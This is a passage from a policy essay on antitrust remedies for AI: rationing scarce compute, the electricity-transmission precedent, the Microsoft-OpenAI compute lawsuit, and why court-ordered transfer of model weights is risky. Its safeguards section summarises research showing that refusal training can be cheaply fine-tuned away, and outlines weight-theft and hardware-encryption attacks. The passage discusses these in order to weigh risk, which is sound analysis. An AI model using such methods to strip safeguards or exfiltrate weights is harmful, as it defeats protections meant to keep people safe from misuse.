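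A low price also gives the owner a reason to supply worse service, because it loses less revenue if a competitor leaves. In Besanson's model, competitors then put less work into their own products, since improvements earn them less when the underlying service is poor. If the price equaled marginal cost, the owner would lose nothing when competitors left, so someone would have to monitor the owner closely.

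### Four ways to ration chips

If the price is below the market rate, competitors will ask for more chips than the order provides. Suppose three of them apply for the 2,000 chips. A company that wants to train a model asks for 3,000 and would bid up to $3 an hour per chip in an auction. The maker of a coding assistant asks for 1,500 and would bid up to $5, and a university asks for 500 and would bid up to $1.

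| Rule | Training company | Coding company | University | How applicants could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, with unused chips passed on | 750 | 750 | 500 | Split into several companies |
| Queue, with the training company first | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | Apply early for chips they may not need |
| Auction | 500 | 1,500 | 0 | Outbid a competitor to keep chips from it |
| 500 chips reserved for research, the rest auctioned | 0 | 1,500 | 500 | Describe commercial work as research |

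Equal shares look fair, but 750 chips may be useless to a company whose training run needs 3,000. The auction sends chips to whoever can earn the most from them and gives the owner more revenue, but it favours companies that already have money. If the largest AI developers could bid, they might win most of the chips that the order was meant to give to their competitors. A reserved quota protects the university, but someone has to decide how much research is worth compared with a better coding assistant.

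Cloud companies already combine several of these rules. Amazon sells large blocks of capacity in advance but holds some back for customers who rent by the hour, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). AI developers ration too. BCG's *Understanding the new economics of AI compute markets* reports that Windsurf introduced hard weekly limits in March 2026. In April, Anthropic began moving business customers to a $20 fee per user plus a charge for each token, explicitly linking the change to the compute shortage. BCG expects that token prices may eventually rise and fall with demand during the day, as wholesale electricity prices do.

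### The precedent of electricity lines

The United States has previously required owners of scarce equipment to share it. In 1996, more than twenty years after the Otter Tail ruling, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered power companies to open their transmission lines to competitors. Each company had to publish standard terms and follow them for its own wholesale trades. It also had to post its spare capacity online and keep the staff who ran the lines separate from those who sold power. It could reserve capacity for the households it already served. If a line was full, the company had to offer to expand it, usually at the new customer's expense.

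The commission also faced the pricing problem in the chip example. It let power companies charge for opportunities they lost by carrying someone else's power, but capped the charge at the cost of expanding the line. The cap stopped an owner from profiting indefinitely from a shortage it could end by adding capacity.

The system worked well enough for large wholesale markets to develop around it, but it needed constant revision. In 2007 the commission found that owners could still discriminate, partly because they calculated their spare capacity inconsistently. Independent operators now run the lines for the owners in much of the country. The queue to connect new power plants also caused trouble, because plants were taken in the order they applied and developers filed speculative requests to hold a place. By the end of 2023, nearly 2,600 gigawatts of projects were waiting, about twice the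 capacity of all existing US power plants. That year the commission decided to prioritize projects that were ready to build and to charge penalties for many late withdrawals.

A regulator of compute would face the same problems and find them harder to solve. A megawatt-hour is the same whoever produces it, whereas chips differ in speed, memory and connections. A chip owner could easily claim that it needed its idle chips as a reserve for busy periods, and sometimes that would be true. Chips also lose much of their value within a few years, and their owners bear the risk that demand will fall, whereas transmission lines last for decades and their owners recover the cost from customers who can't go elsewhere.

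The case for a duty to share is also weaker for chips than for transmission lines. Building a second transmission line beside the first would usually be wasteful, and a town can't use a line in another state. But several companies build data centres, and most AI customers don't mind which state the chips they use are in.

### Chips, memory and power in late 2026

Customers can choose between suppliers only if some of them have chips to rent. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in late 2026 that its cloud business, AWS, had sold most of its big blocks of capacity through 2027 and allocated part of 2028. InfoQ also reported that engineers had trouble renting even ordinary servers by the hour, and that other cloud companies had similar problems.

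Prices also point to a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The H100 dates from 2022, so its price would normally have been falling. Capacity rented by the hour had sold out, and customers who had it refused to give it up even when the price rose. Hoarding makes sense for each customer, but it leaves fewer chips for everyone else.

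Making more AI chips requires fast memory as well as processors, and a factory has to join the two in a single package. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reported in June that growing bottlenecks in memory and packaging were affecting cloud prices and companies' access to chips. Finished chips then need power. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), Amazon is allegedly receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment every month, although some of its sites aren't ready and have no electricity. A start-up that won the right to buy chips could also lack the power to run them, and it would have less money to keep going while it waited.

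Supply is growing fast, but demand may be growing faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put growth in the number of tokens the world could serve at three to four times, and projected that the largest data-centre companies would spend $770 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand at current prices is growing about tenfold a year. The demand estimate is very rough, since it puts current demand anywhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. If it is roughly right, the shortage will probably still exist when a duty could take effect.

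Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds the largest share, around 25% of all compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that is on chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. These figures omit some owners and treat chips as interchangeable, which they aren't.

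This is a concentrated market, but a 25% share is far below what US courts normally accept as monopoly power, and they don't usually add separate companies' shares together. The leading developers probably don't control most AI compute either, though in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects that they could take a much larger share within a few years. A plaintiff would have a better chance with a narrower market, such as large connected clusters available for rent, if it could show that customers had no good substitute.

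### Public compute, chip priority and cloud inquiries

Governments can increase access to compute without taking it from a particular company. For example, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers time on government supercomputers and on capacity donated by companies. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations centre. The pilot is for research and teaching, so it doesn't help a company that wants to sell a chatbot.

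The EU goes further. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 sites for AI Factories, public centres built around supercomputers, which start-ups and other small firms can use for free. It rations access by the size of the request. Small users get up to 5,000 chip-hours, first come, first served, while requests for more than 50,000 go through a competitive review. The EU also plans up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. All five would have about 500,000 chips, compared with the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, although newer chips are considerably more powerful than an H100.

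Public buyers compete with everyone else for the same chips and grid connections, so these programmes change who gets compute more than how much there is. Their advantage is that the government pays for the capacity it gives away.

The GAIN AI Act is the closest US proposal to a duty to sell chips. Before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern, a seller would have had to offer them to US buyers and certify that it had no backlog of US orders. The Senate included the proposal in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final version that December. Nvidia opposed it and denied that its foreign sales deprived US customers. A January 2026 export rule for certain chips sold to China kept part of the idea. Sellers have to certify that the United States has enough supply, and can't ship China more than half the volume they sell to US customers.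 Neither the bill nor the rule would stop the largest US companies from buying every chip that stays in the country.

Competition authorities have mainly looked at whether cloud customers can switch providers. In July 2025, a UK inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the British cloud market, and recommended that the competition authority consider special rules for both. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether to designate the two companies' cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching, and bans switching charges from January 2027. These measures would help a customer move its work from Amazon to Google only if Google had chips available.

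Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that some investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in AI developers required the developer to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud service. Such a deal can give a young company funding and scarce chips. It can also make the company dependent on a competitor, which is the complaint in a lawsuit over OpenAI.

### The lawsuit over OpenAI's compute

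On 13 October 2025, eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in California. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed by Bathaee Dunne LLP, alleges that Microsoft's contract forced OpenAI to get its compute only from Microsoft. Microsoft was developing Copilot at the same time. The subscribers say Microsoft held back compute, which made ChatGPT more expensive, slower and less capable than it would otherwise have been.

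The subscribers' main evidence is that Microsoft let OpenAI buy compute from Google in June 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI's token prices immediately fell by 80% and it released features it had delayed. But OpenAI said at the time that it had made the model in question cheaper to run, which would also explain a price cut. The cut also applied to the API, while the complaint's own account of the plaintiffs shows that ChatGPT Plus cost about $20 a month in 2023 and still did in October 2025. To prove that they overpaid, the subscribers would therefore have to rely mostly on the quality of the service.

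The plaintiffs asked for damages, an order invalidating the agreement and, if necessary, the sale or separation of Microsoft's generative AI business. They didn't ask the court to decide how much compute OpenAI should get.

At a hearing in April 2026, Microsoft called the subscribers' injury indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge has since refused to send the claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. Losing the antitrust claim leaves the case much weaker, at least for now.

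Microsoft and OpenAI have loosened their ties by negotiation. In late October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right to match other suppliers' offers of compute to OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that Microsoft also dropped its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in April 2026. OpenAI had enough bargaining power to get these terms without a court order, but a smaller developer might not.

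### What a court could realistically order

If a court found that a cloud company had used exclusive contracts to protect a monopoly, it could ban those contracts. As with the limits on Google's default deals, enforcers would mostly have to examine contracts. They wouldn't have to set a price or decide who deserves chips. The court could also stop the cloud company from refusing chips to a developer because the developer also rents from another provider.

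A court should be careful about copying the one-year limit on default search contracts. A phone maker can change its default search engine every year at little cost, but a data centre takes years to plan and build, and lenders want to know that someone will pay for it. A court could therefore let a developer commit to buying a set amount of compute for ten years, as long as it remained free to buy more elsewhere.

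Ending exclusivity doesn't create more chips, so if OpenAI moves some of its work to Google during a shortage, another Google customer may have to wait. But OpenAI no longer depends on one competitor's decisions, and suppliers have a reason to build more capacity to win OpenAI's business.

A court could also make unused capacity available by requiring the cloud company to let customers resell reserved chip time they don't need, or to offer idle chips for short periods. In the example above, this would use the owner's 1,000 idle chips at a cost of $1 an hour without displacing anything. The competitors would get fewer than 2,000 chips and might have to give them back at short notice, which would suit testing and small training jobs better than a public chatbot.

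Ordering the full 2,000 would be much harder. The court would have to decide how many chips the owner really needed, set a price that changed with demand, and choose among applicants. If the owner had already sold its capacity through 2027, the court would also have to take chips from customers who had done nothing wrong. In a direct claim for access, the shortage would give the owner a defence, because the MCI test requires that sharing be feasible.

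Lawmakers who want to reserve computing capacity for small companies or researchers could offer owners of new data centres something valuable in return, such as a faster grid connection or cheap public land. Owners would know about the duty before they invested and could turn down the deal. A regulator would still have to ration the reserved chips, but it wouldn't have to take them from existing users.

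## Why handing over model weights differs from handing over index data

A competitor that couldn't get chips through a court might rent them and ask for the model weights instead. The Final Judgment treats trained models differently from data, although weights, like Google's index data, can be shared without the owner losing the use of them.

### What the judgment excludes

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the clause on user-side data doesn't require Google to disclose intellectual property or trade secrets, "such as algorithms, ranking signals, or post-trained LLMs". A post-trained LLM is a large language model that has had further training after learning to predict text. Google's search team, for example, post-trains Gemini models for search. The items the court listed are only examples, so the exclusion would almost certainly cover Google's unpublished base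 models too.

Both sides accepted a limit of this kind. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia printed their drafts side by side, and the plaintiffs' draft contained the exclusion, which repeats a passage in the Remedies opinion. Google's draft excluded "the model itself" and a longer list of scores and search terms. Judge Mehta chose the plaintiffs' wording. He did not have to decide whether he could order Google to hand over a model, because the plaintiffs didn't ask for one.

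Mehta came closest to the question of handing over model weights when he ruled on RankEmbed, a Google ranking model. He found that models trained on RankEmbed's click data had directly contributed to Google's lead in quality, and he called the data a fruit of the violation. He ordered Google to share the data but let it keep the model. If a plaintiff proved that a frontier model had learned from illegally gained user data, the same reasoning would support a claim to the data, but not clearly to the weights.

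In its brief after the remedies hearing, Google (2025) argued that forced disclosure would harm innovation by "cloning its proprietary assets". Judge Mehta answered that raw user data didn't carry the risk of cloning that had worried the courts in the Microsoft case. His answer wouldn't apply to model weights, because a copy of a model's weights is a clone of the model.

The exclusion doesn't stop a court from ordering a transfer in another case. US regulators have treated a model as something a company can gain illegally. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. But deleting a model takes away the company's gain without giving it to a competitor. A plaintiff who wanted the weights couldn't cite the search judgment as a precedent for sharing them, and would have to explain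 why Mehta's distinction between data and models shouldn't apply.

### A catalogue and a working product

The index data are a catalogue from which a competitor still has to build a search engine. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that deciding which pages to crawl, then crawling and indexing them, costs more than getting the list of addresses. Google also has far more signals about which pages matter or have changed. Microsoft has so few of these signals by comparison that it organised an industry scheme in which websites report their own updates.

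A competitor that receives weights can have a working model as soon as it loads them onto suitable chips with the code to run them. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or one terabyte in total. Sixteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it and leave some room for users' conversations. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $38 an hour. A popular chatbot would need many more chips, but the competitor wouldn't have to train anything.

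The table compares the two with API access.

| | Index data | API access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient can do | Find pages to crawl for its own search engine | Get answers for as long as the developer supplies them | Run, study and change the model on its own hardware |
| Cost of copying | Preparing and sending the data | No copy changes hands, but every answer uses compute | Probably under $100 to send a one-terabyte file |
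| How fast the value fades | From the first day, as web pages change | Slowly, if the duty covers new models | Within months for a company competing with the best models |
| Whether the owner can withdraw access | Only by refusing future data | Yes, within minutes | No, if the recipient keeps a copy |
| Whether safeguards survive | The catalogue needs few, since it mostly describes public pages | Mostly, because the developer runs and updates them | Only if the recipient keeps them |

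The judgment's marginal-cost price would be much harder to defend for model weights, because copying them costs so little. A competitor would pay less than $100 and contribute nothing to the cost of training. Index data are cheap too, but a company that buys them still has to invest before it can compete. Ten companies with the same weights could start selling the same model almost at once, and competition would push its price towards the cost of the chips. Customers would benefit for a while, but the developer would have little reason to pay for the next model.

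### Copies that nobody can recall

Google already says that sharing data is irreversible. It argued that it could not recover exposed trade secrets even if it won its appeal (Godoy, 2026, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*). In a later filing, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*, it objected to having to "irreversibly disclose" valuable assets and user data.

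Public Knowledge (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued in its brief that the data aren't trade secrets, that the judgment contains robust safeguards and that disruption to a business isn't irreparable harm. For the index data, this argument is better than Google's. If Google won, a judge could order competitors to delete the data, and any copy a competitor secretly kept would become less accurate every week. Google's point is stronger for user-side data, which can include private searches.

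An order to delete weights would be hard to enforce. A terabyte of weights fits on a portable drive, and a copy works as well as the original. By the time an appeals court ruled, the recipient might also have modified the model or trained another one on its answers. The judge would then have to decide whether the recipient must destroy those models too, including any that its customers depended on.

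Model weights are difficult to recall once they leak. In 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights online. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) recounts that Meta sent takedown requests to websites hosting copies, then gave up as the copies spread and people contested the requests. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early-access customers had leaked a version of a model. Mistral had chosen that customer, whereas a court order could force a developer to supply companies it doesn't trust.

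More recipients also mean more chances of a leak. Suppose each company holding the weights has a 2% chance of leaking them each year, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance of a leak from one company is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With ten companies, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. These figures are illustrative, but even careful recipients would together create a much larger risk than the developer alone.

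A licence would give a developer little protection if its weights leaked. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright probably doesn't protect weights, because they are functional and an automated process produces them. A contract would bind the company that signed it, but not a stranger who downloaded a leaked copy. A developer that sells API access can ban an account, as OpenAI did when a political group used its model to imitate a presidential candidate. Once the weights are public, the developer can only look for misuse and sue. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, even after clear violations. They think terms that restrict competition would be even harder to enforce.

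A court order could be stronger than an ordinary licence because the judge could punish a recipient that violated the order, but the punishment wouldn't recover the weights.

### Safeguards, security and export rules

A recipient of a model's weights can leave out the safeguards that developers put around the model, such as filters that check prompts and answers. Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can reverse this. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained the largest Llama 2 chat model on a single graphics processor for under $200. In their tests, the retrained model refused only about 1% of harmful requests and largely kept its general abilities.

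Some protections are harder to remove through further training. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, but could still use the information when it was in the prompt. This method may suit narrow subjects such as biological weapons, but it is less suitable for hacking because the knowledge needed to break into software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

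Recipients would also have to protect the weights from theft. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, listed 38 ways to attack the systems that hold weights. They concluded that defending against the most capable governments would take years of work and help from national-security agencies. Attackers' tools have since improved, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's models suggest that an attacker may no longer need a large team of experts.

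One way to protect weights is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that store them, as Anthropic began doing in 2025. If a developer allowed one gigabyte an hour (an invented limit), a thief would need about six weeks to remove the one-terabyte model, giving staff time to notice. An order to hand over the weights would require the developer to bypass this limit for the whole file and trust each recipient to set up its own. The security audits in the Google case could be a starting point, but the standard would have to be far higher, and a start-up might not be able to afford to meet it.

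The US government has also tried to control exports of weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, unless anyone could download them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it.

Without that rule, the government can still act against particular models, as it did with its June 2026 order to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could disable both models, but if ten competitors had held the weights, it couldn't have switched off their copies. Each competitor would have needed to exclude foreign users and probably some of its own engineers. A court that ordered a transfer would therefore need to check both that the recipient was a US company and who within it could access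 the weights.

### Weights that anyone can already download

Companies regularly publish powerful model weights. Any developer can download, study or adapt Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, for example. If publication is acceptable, it may seem odd to call a transfer to a few certified companies too dangerous.

Open model weights have several benefits. Researchers can inspect an open model and repeat experiments on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw the model. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patients' records there. Several cloud companies can host the same model and compete on price. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, reviewed the evidence on open weights and found too little to justify restrictions at the time, but it recommended monitoring the risks.

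Henderson and Lemley also see good reasons not to let developers control everything people do with a model. Restrictive terms can discourage honest research and limit competition. They would rather have laws that ban particular harmful uses than leave developers to write the rules.

These arguments support a right to publish weights and a wider choice of open models, but they don't justify forcing a developer to hand over a model it has kept closed. A developer that publishes weights can choose which model to release, test it first and remove dangerous knowledge from its training data. It can also plan to earn money another way, such as by selling cloud services. But a court might order the transfer of a model whose developer had relied on filters and account checks for safety.

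The existence of open models also weakens the case for a compulsory transfer. If the closed model is no better than the best open one, handing it over adds little risk but gives the competitor little benefit. The competitor would benefit most from a model far ahead of the open ones, but leaking that model would also do the most harm. There are exceptions, such as a company that has built its product on a particular model and might value those exact weights after the developer retires it, even if open models are better on average.

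### The AT&T patents

The best historical evidence for compulsory licensing comes from AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system. The government sued it in 1949 for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. In a 1956 settlement, AT&T agreed to license its 7,820 existing patents without charging royalties, except to three companies that already had licensing agreements. The patents made up about 1.3% of all unexpired US patents and included the transistor and other inventions from AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs.

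In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler and colleagues studied the effects of AT&T's settlement. They used patent citations as a rough measure of later innovation, because inventors applying for a patent cite the earlier patents their invention builds on. They matched AT&T's patents with other companies' patents from the same year and field that had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit, then compared how often other companies cited each group after the settlement.

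A 2017 version of the study estimated that the settlement increased innovation based on AT&T's patents by about 17% in the first five years. Small and young companies accounted for most of the increase. But the study found no increase in innovation in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. AT&T still bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a competitor with a better telephone switch had few customers to sell it to.

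The study is good evidence that a dominant company's patents can hold back innovation and that free licences can help. It also suggests that sharing technology doesn't open a market if the monopolist still controls access to customers. The Justice Department similarly argues that data sharing needs to come with a ban on default payments. Access to an AI model might therefore lead to new medical or industrial products without helping anyone compete with the dominant chatbot.

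Patents, however, are public. Anyone could read AT&T's patents before the 1956 settlement, which removed the risk that AT&T would sue or demand royalties. A licensee still had to design, build and sell a product. Model weights get much of their commercial value from being secret, and a competitor that received them would have a working model. Letting competitors use a developer's patented training methods would be closer to the AT&T settlement, but it might achieve little, because secrecy and the cost of compute seem to hold AI companies back more than patents do.

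### Microsoft's protocol licences

The Microsoft case is more recent and, according to a California Lawyers Association article, heavily influenced Judge Mehta's rulings. The 2002 judgment required Microsoft to license its communications protocols, the rules Windows computers use to exchange messages with Microsoft's servers. A competitor could use them to make its own server software work with Windows.

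The specifications showed competitors how to connect to Windows, but competitors still had to write their own programs because they didn't get a copy of Windows or of Microsoft's server software. The equivalent for a frontier model would be a description of its API that let a customer connect the same software to another developer's model. Developers sometimes publish such specifications voluntarily, as Anthropic did in 2024 with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data.

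Even this modest duty took years to carry out. Microsoft's first documents were incomplete and hard to use, and it had to rewrite them. In January 2008, more than five years after the judgment, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that competitors still didn't have complete and accurate documentation, and she extended the parts of the judgment that were about to expire. A month later, Microsoft put thousands of pages of documentation on its website for free. The last of the judgment's obligations didn't end until 2011.

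Handing over weights would be simpler in one respect, because the recipient could quickly test whether the model worked, though the developer would still have to supply the code that runs it and any tools it depends on. But a developer that gave its weights to the wrong company would have handed over the finished product, whereas a competitor that received too much information about a Microsoft protocol would still have had to build a server.

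### What a transfer would be worth after the delay

AT&T's case took seven years to settle, but a US patent then lasted 17 years, so many of the licences were still valuable. A frontier model loses its lead much faster. The best open-weight model trails the best closed models by about three months, and the best American open-weight model trails them by about six. In the search case, Mehta refused to suspend the sharing duties in May 2026, 21 months after the liability ruling, and MLex reported that data sharing was still months away.

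The table covers a hypothetical case in which a court orders a single transfer, these gaps stay the same, and the recipient needs two months to secure, test and adapt the model.

| Model covered by the order | Compared with the best open model | Compared with the best American open model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's best model at the time of the liability ruling, available to the recipient 21 months later | 18 months behind | 15 months behind |
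| The developer's best model on the day of the transfer, in use two months later | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |

If the order named a model that existed at the time of the ruling, the recipient would get a worse model than it could download for free. An order that covered the newest model would give it a lead of four months at most, though that could matter to a company whose customers won't use a Chinese model. The calculation also leaves out the time before the liability ruling. The government sued Google in October 2020, and an order limited to models that existed then would now give the recipient GPT-3, the leading language model at the time.

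Interim orders can be faster. The Italian competition authority acted within about two months when Meta excluded other companies' chatbots from WhatsApp. But if the company later wins, a judge can easily undo an order about access to an app, and can't undo a transfer of weights that competitors have already copied. A court that ordered a transfer sooner would also know less about whether the developer had broken the law.

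Repeated transfers would keep the competitor up to date, but they would also force the developer to hand over each new model shortly after paying to train it. Mehta refused to order even regular updates of Google's index data, saying they went beyond curing the harm. A duty to sell API access avoids much of this problem, because the developer can add a new model to the service without giving away the weights.

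### Customisation, secured hosting and escrow

An ordinary API may be too limited for a competitor that wants to change how a model behaves. The developer could instead let the competitor customise the model on the developer's servers. A company that checks contracts, for example, could upload 5,000 contracts with its lawyers' corrections. The developer would use these to train a small set of additional weights, and run them with the original model whenever the company sent a request.

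Some developers already sell a service that trains additional weights on a customer's examples. The customer gets a model suited to its work, while the developer keeps the original weights and can withdraw access. But the customer has to show the developer its examples, which could reveal what makes its product good. It also can't take the customised model elsewhere, because the additional weights don't work without the original ones.

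Customisation can also remove safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, including Henderson, used OpenAI's own customisation service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. The training cost less than $0.20, and the model then complied with many harmful requests it had refused before. A developer that runs the customisation service can screen the examples, test the customised model and filter its answers, but it can do none of this once it has handed over the weights.

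Under secured hosting, the developer would supply the weights to a cloud company, which would run the model for the competitor without letting the competitor copy the weights. The host could keep the competitor's prompts and examples from the developer. It could also apply the same service standards to every customer, which would make it harder for the developer to favour its own products. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already host other developers' closed models, so a court wouldn't have to invent the arrangement.

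A neutral host would be hard to find. The largest cloud companies sell their own AI products, and smaller ones may lack chips or strong security. Some chips can encrypt data while they work on it, which helps protect the weights and prompts from the host's staff. But in October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several widely used versions of this protection with less than $1,000 of equipment, so the host would still need guarded buildings and trustworthy employees. Someone would also have to watch for misuse, since the developer could no longer see the prompts.

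With escrow, the developer would deposit the weights with an independent agent, who would release them only after a specified event. Business customers already use escrow for ordinary software, in case the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining it. For model weights, the event could be the developer's bankruptcy, its retirement of a model that customers still need, or a court's finding that it had wrongly cut off a customer.

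Escrow would protect customers better than it would help competitors. It gives nobody access while the developer is supplying the model properly, and the model may be old by the time the agent releases it. The deposit would also have to include the code and instructions for running the model, and the agent would need to test them, since an untested file might not work when a customer needed it. The agent's copy would also be another target for thieves.

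A court could reduce that risk by keeping the deposit offline and releasing it only to a secured host, never to a customer. It could also order the deposit during an appeal, which would stop the developer from deleting the model and competitors from using it before the ruling. In the search case, a model deposited at the time of the Final Judgment would have spent a year in escrow by now, with the appeal still undecided. That model would be of little use to a company competing with the newest models, but customers could keep running products that depended on it.
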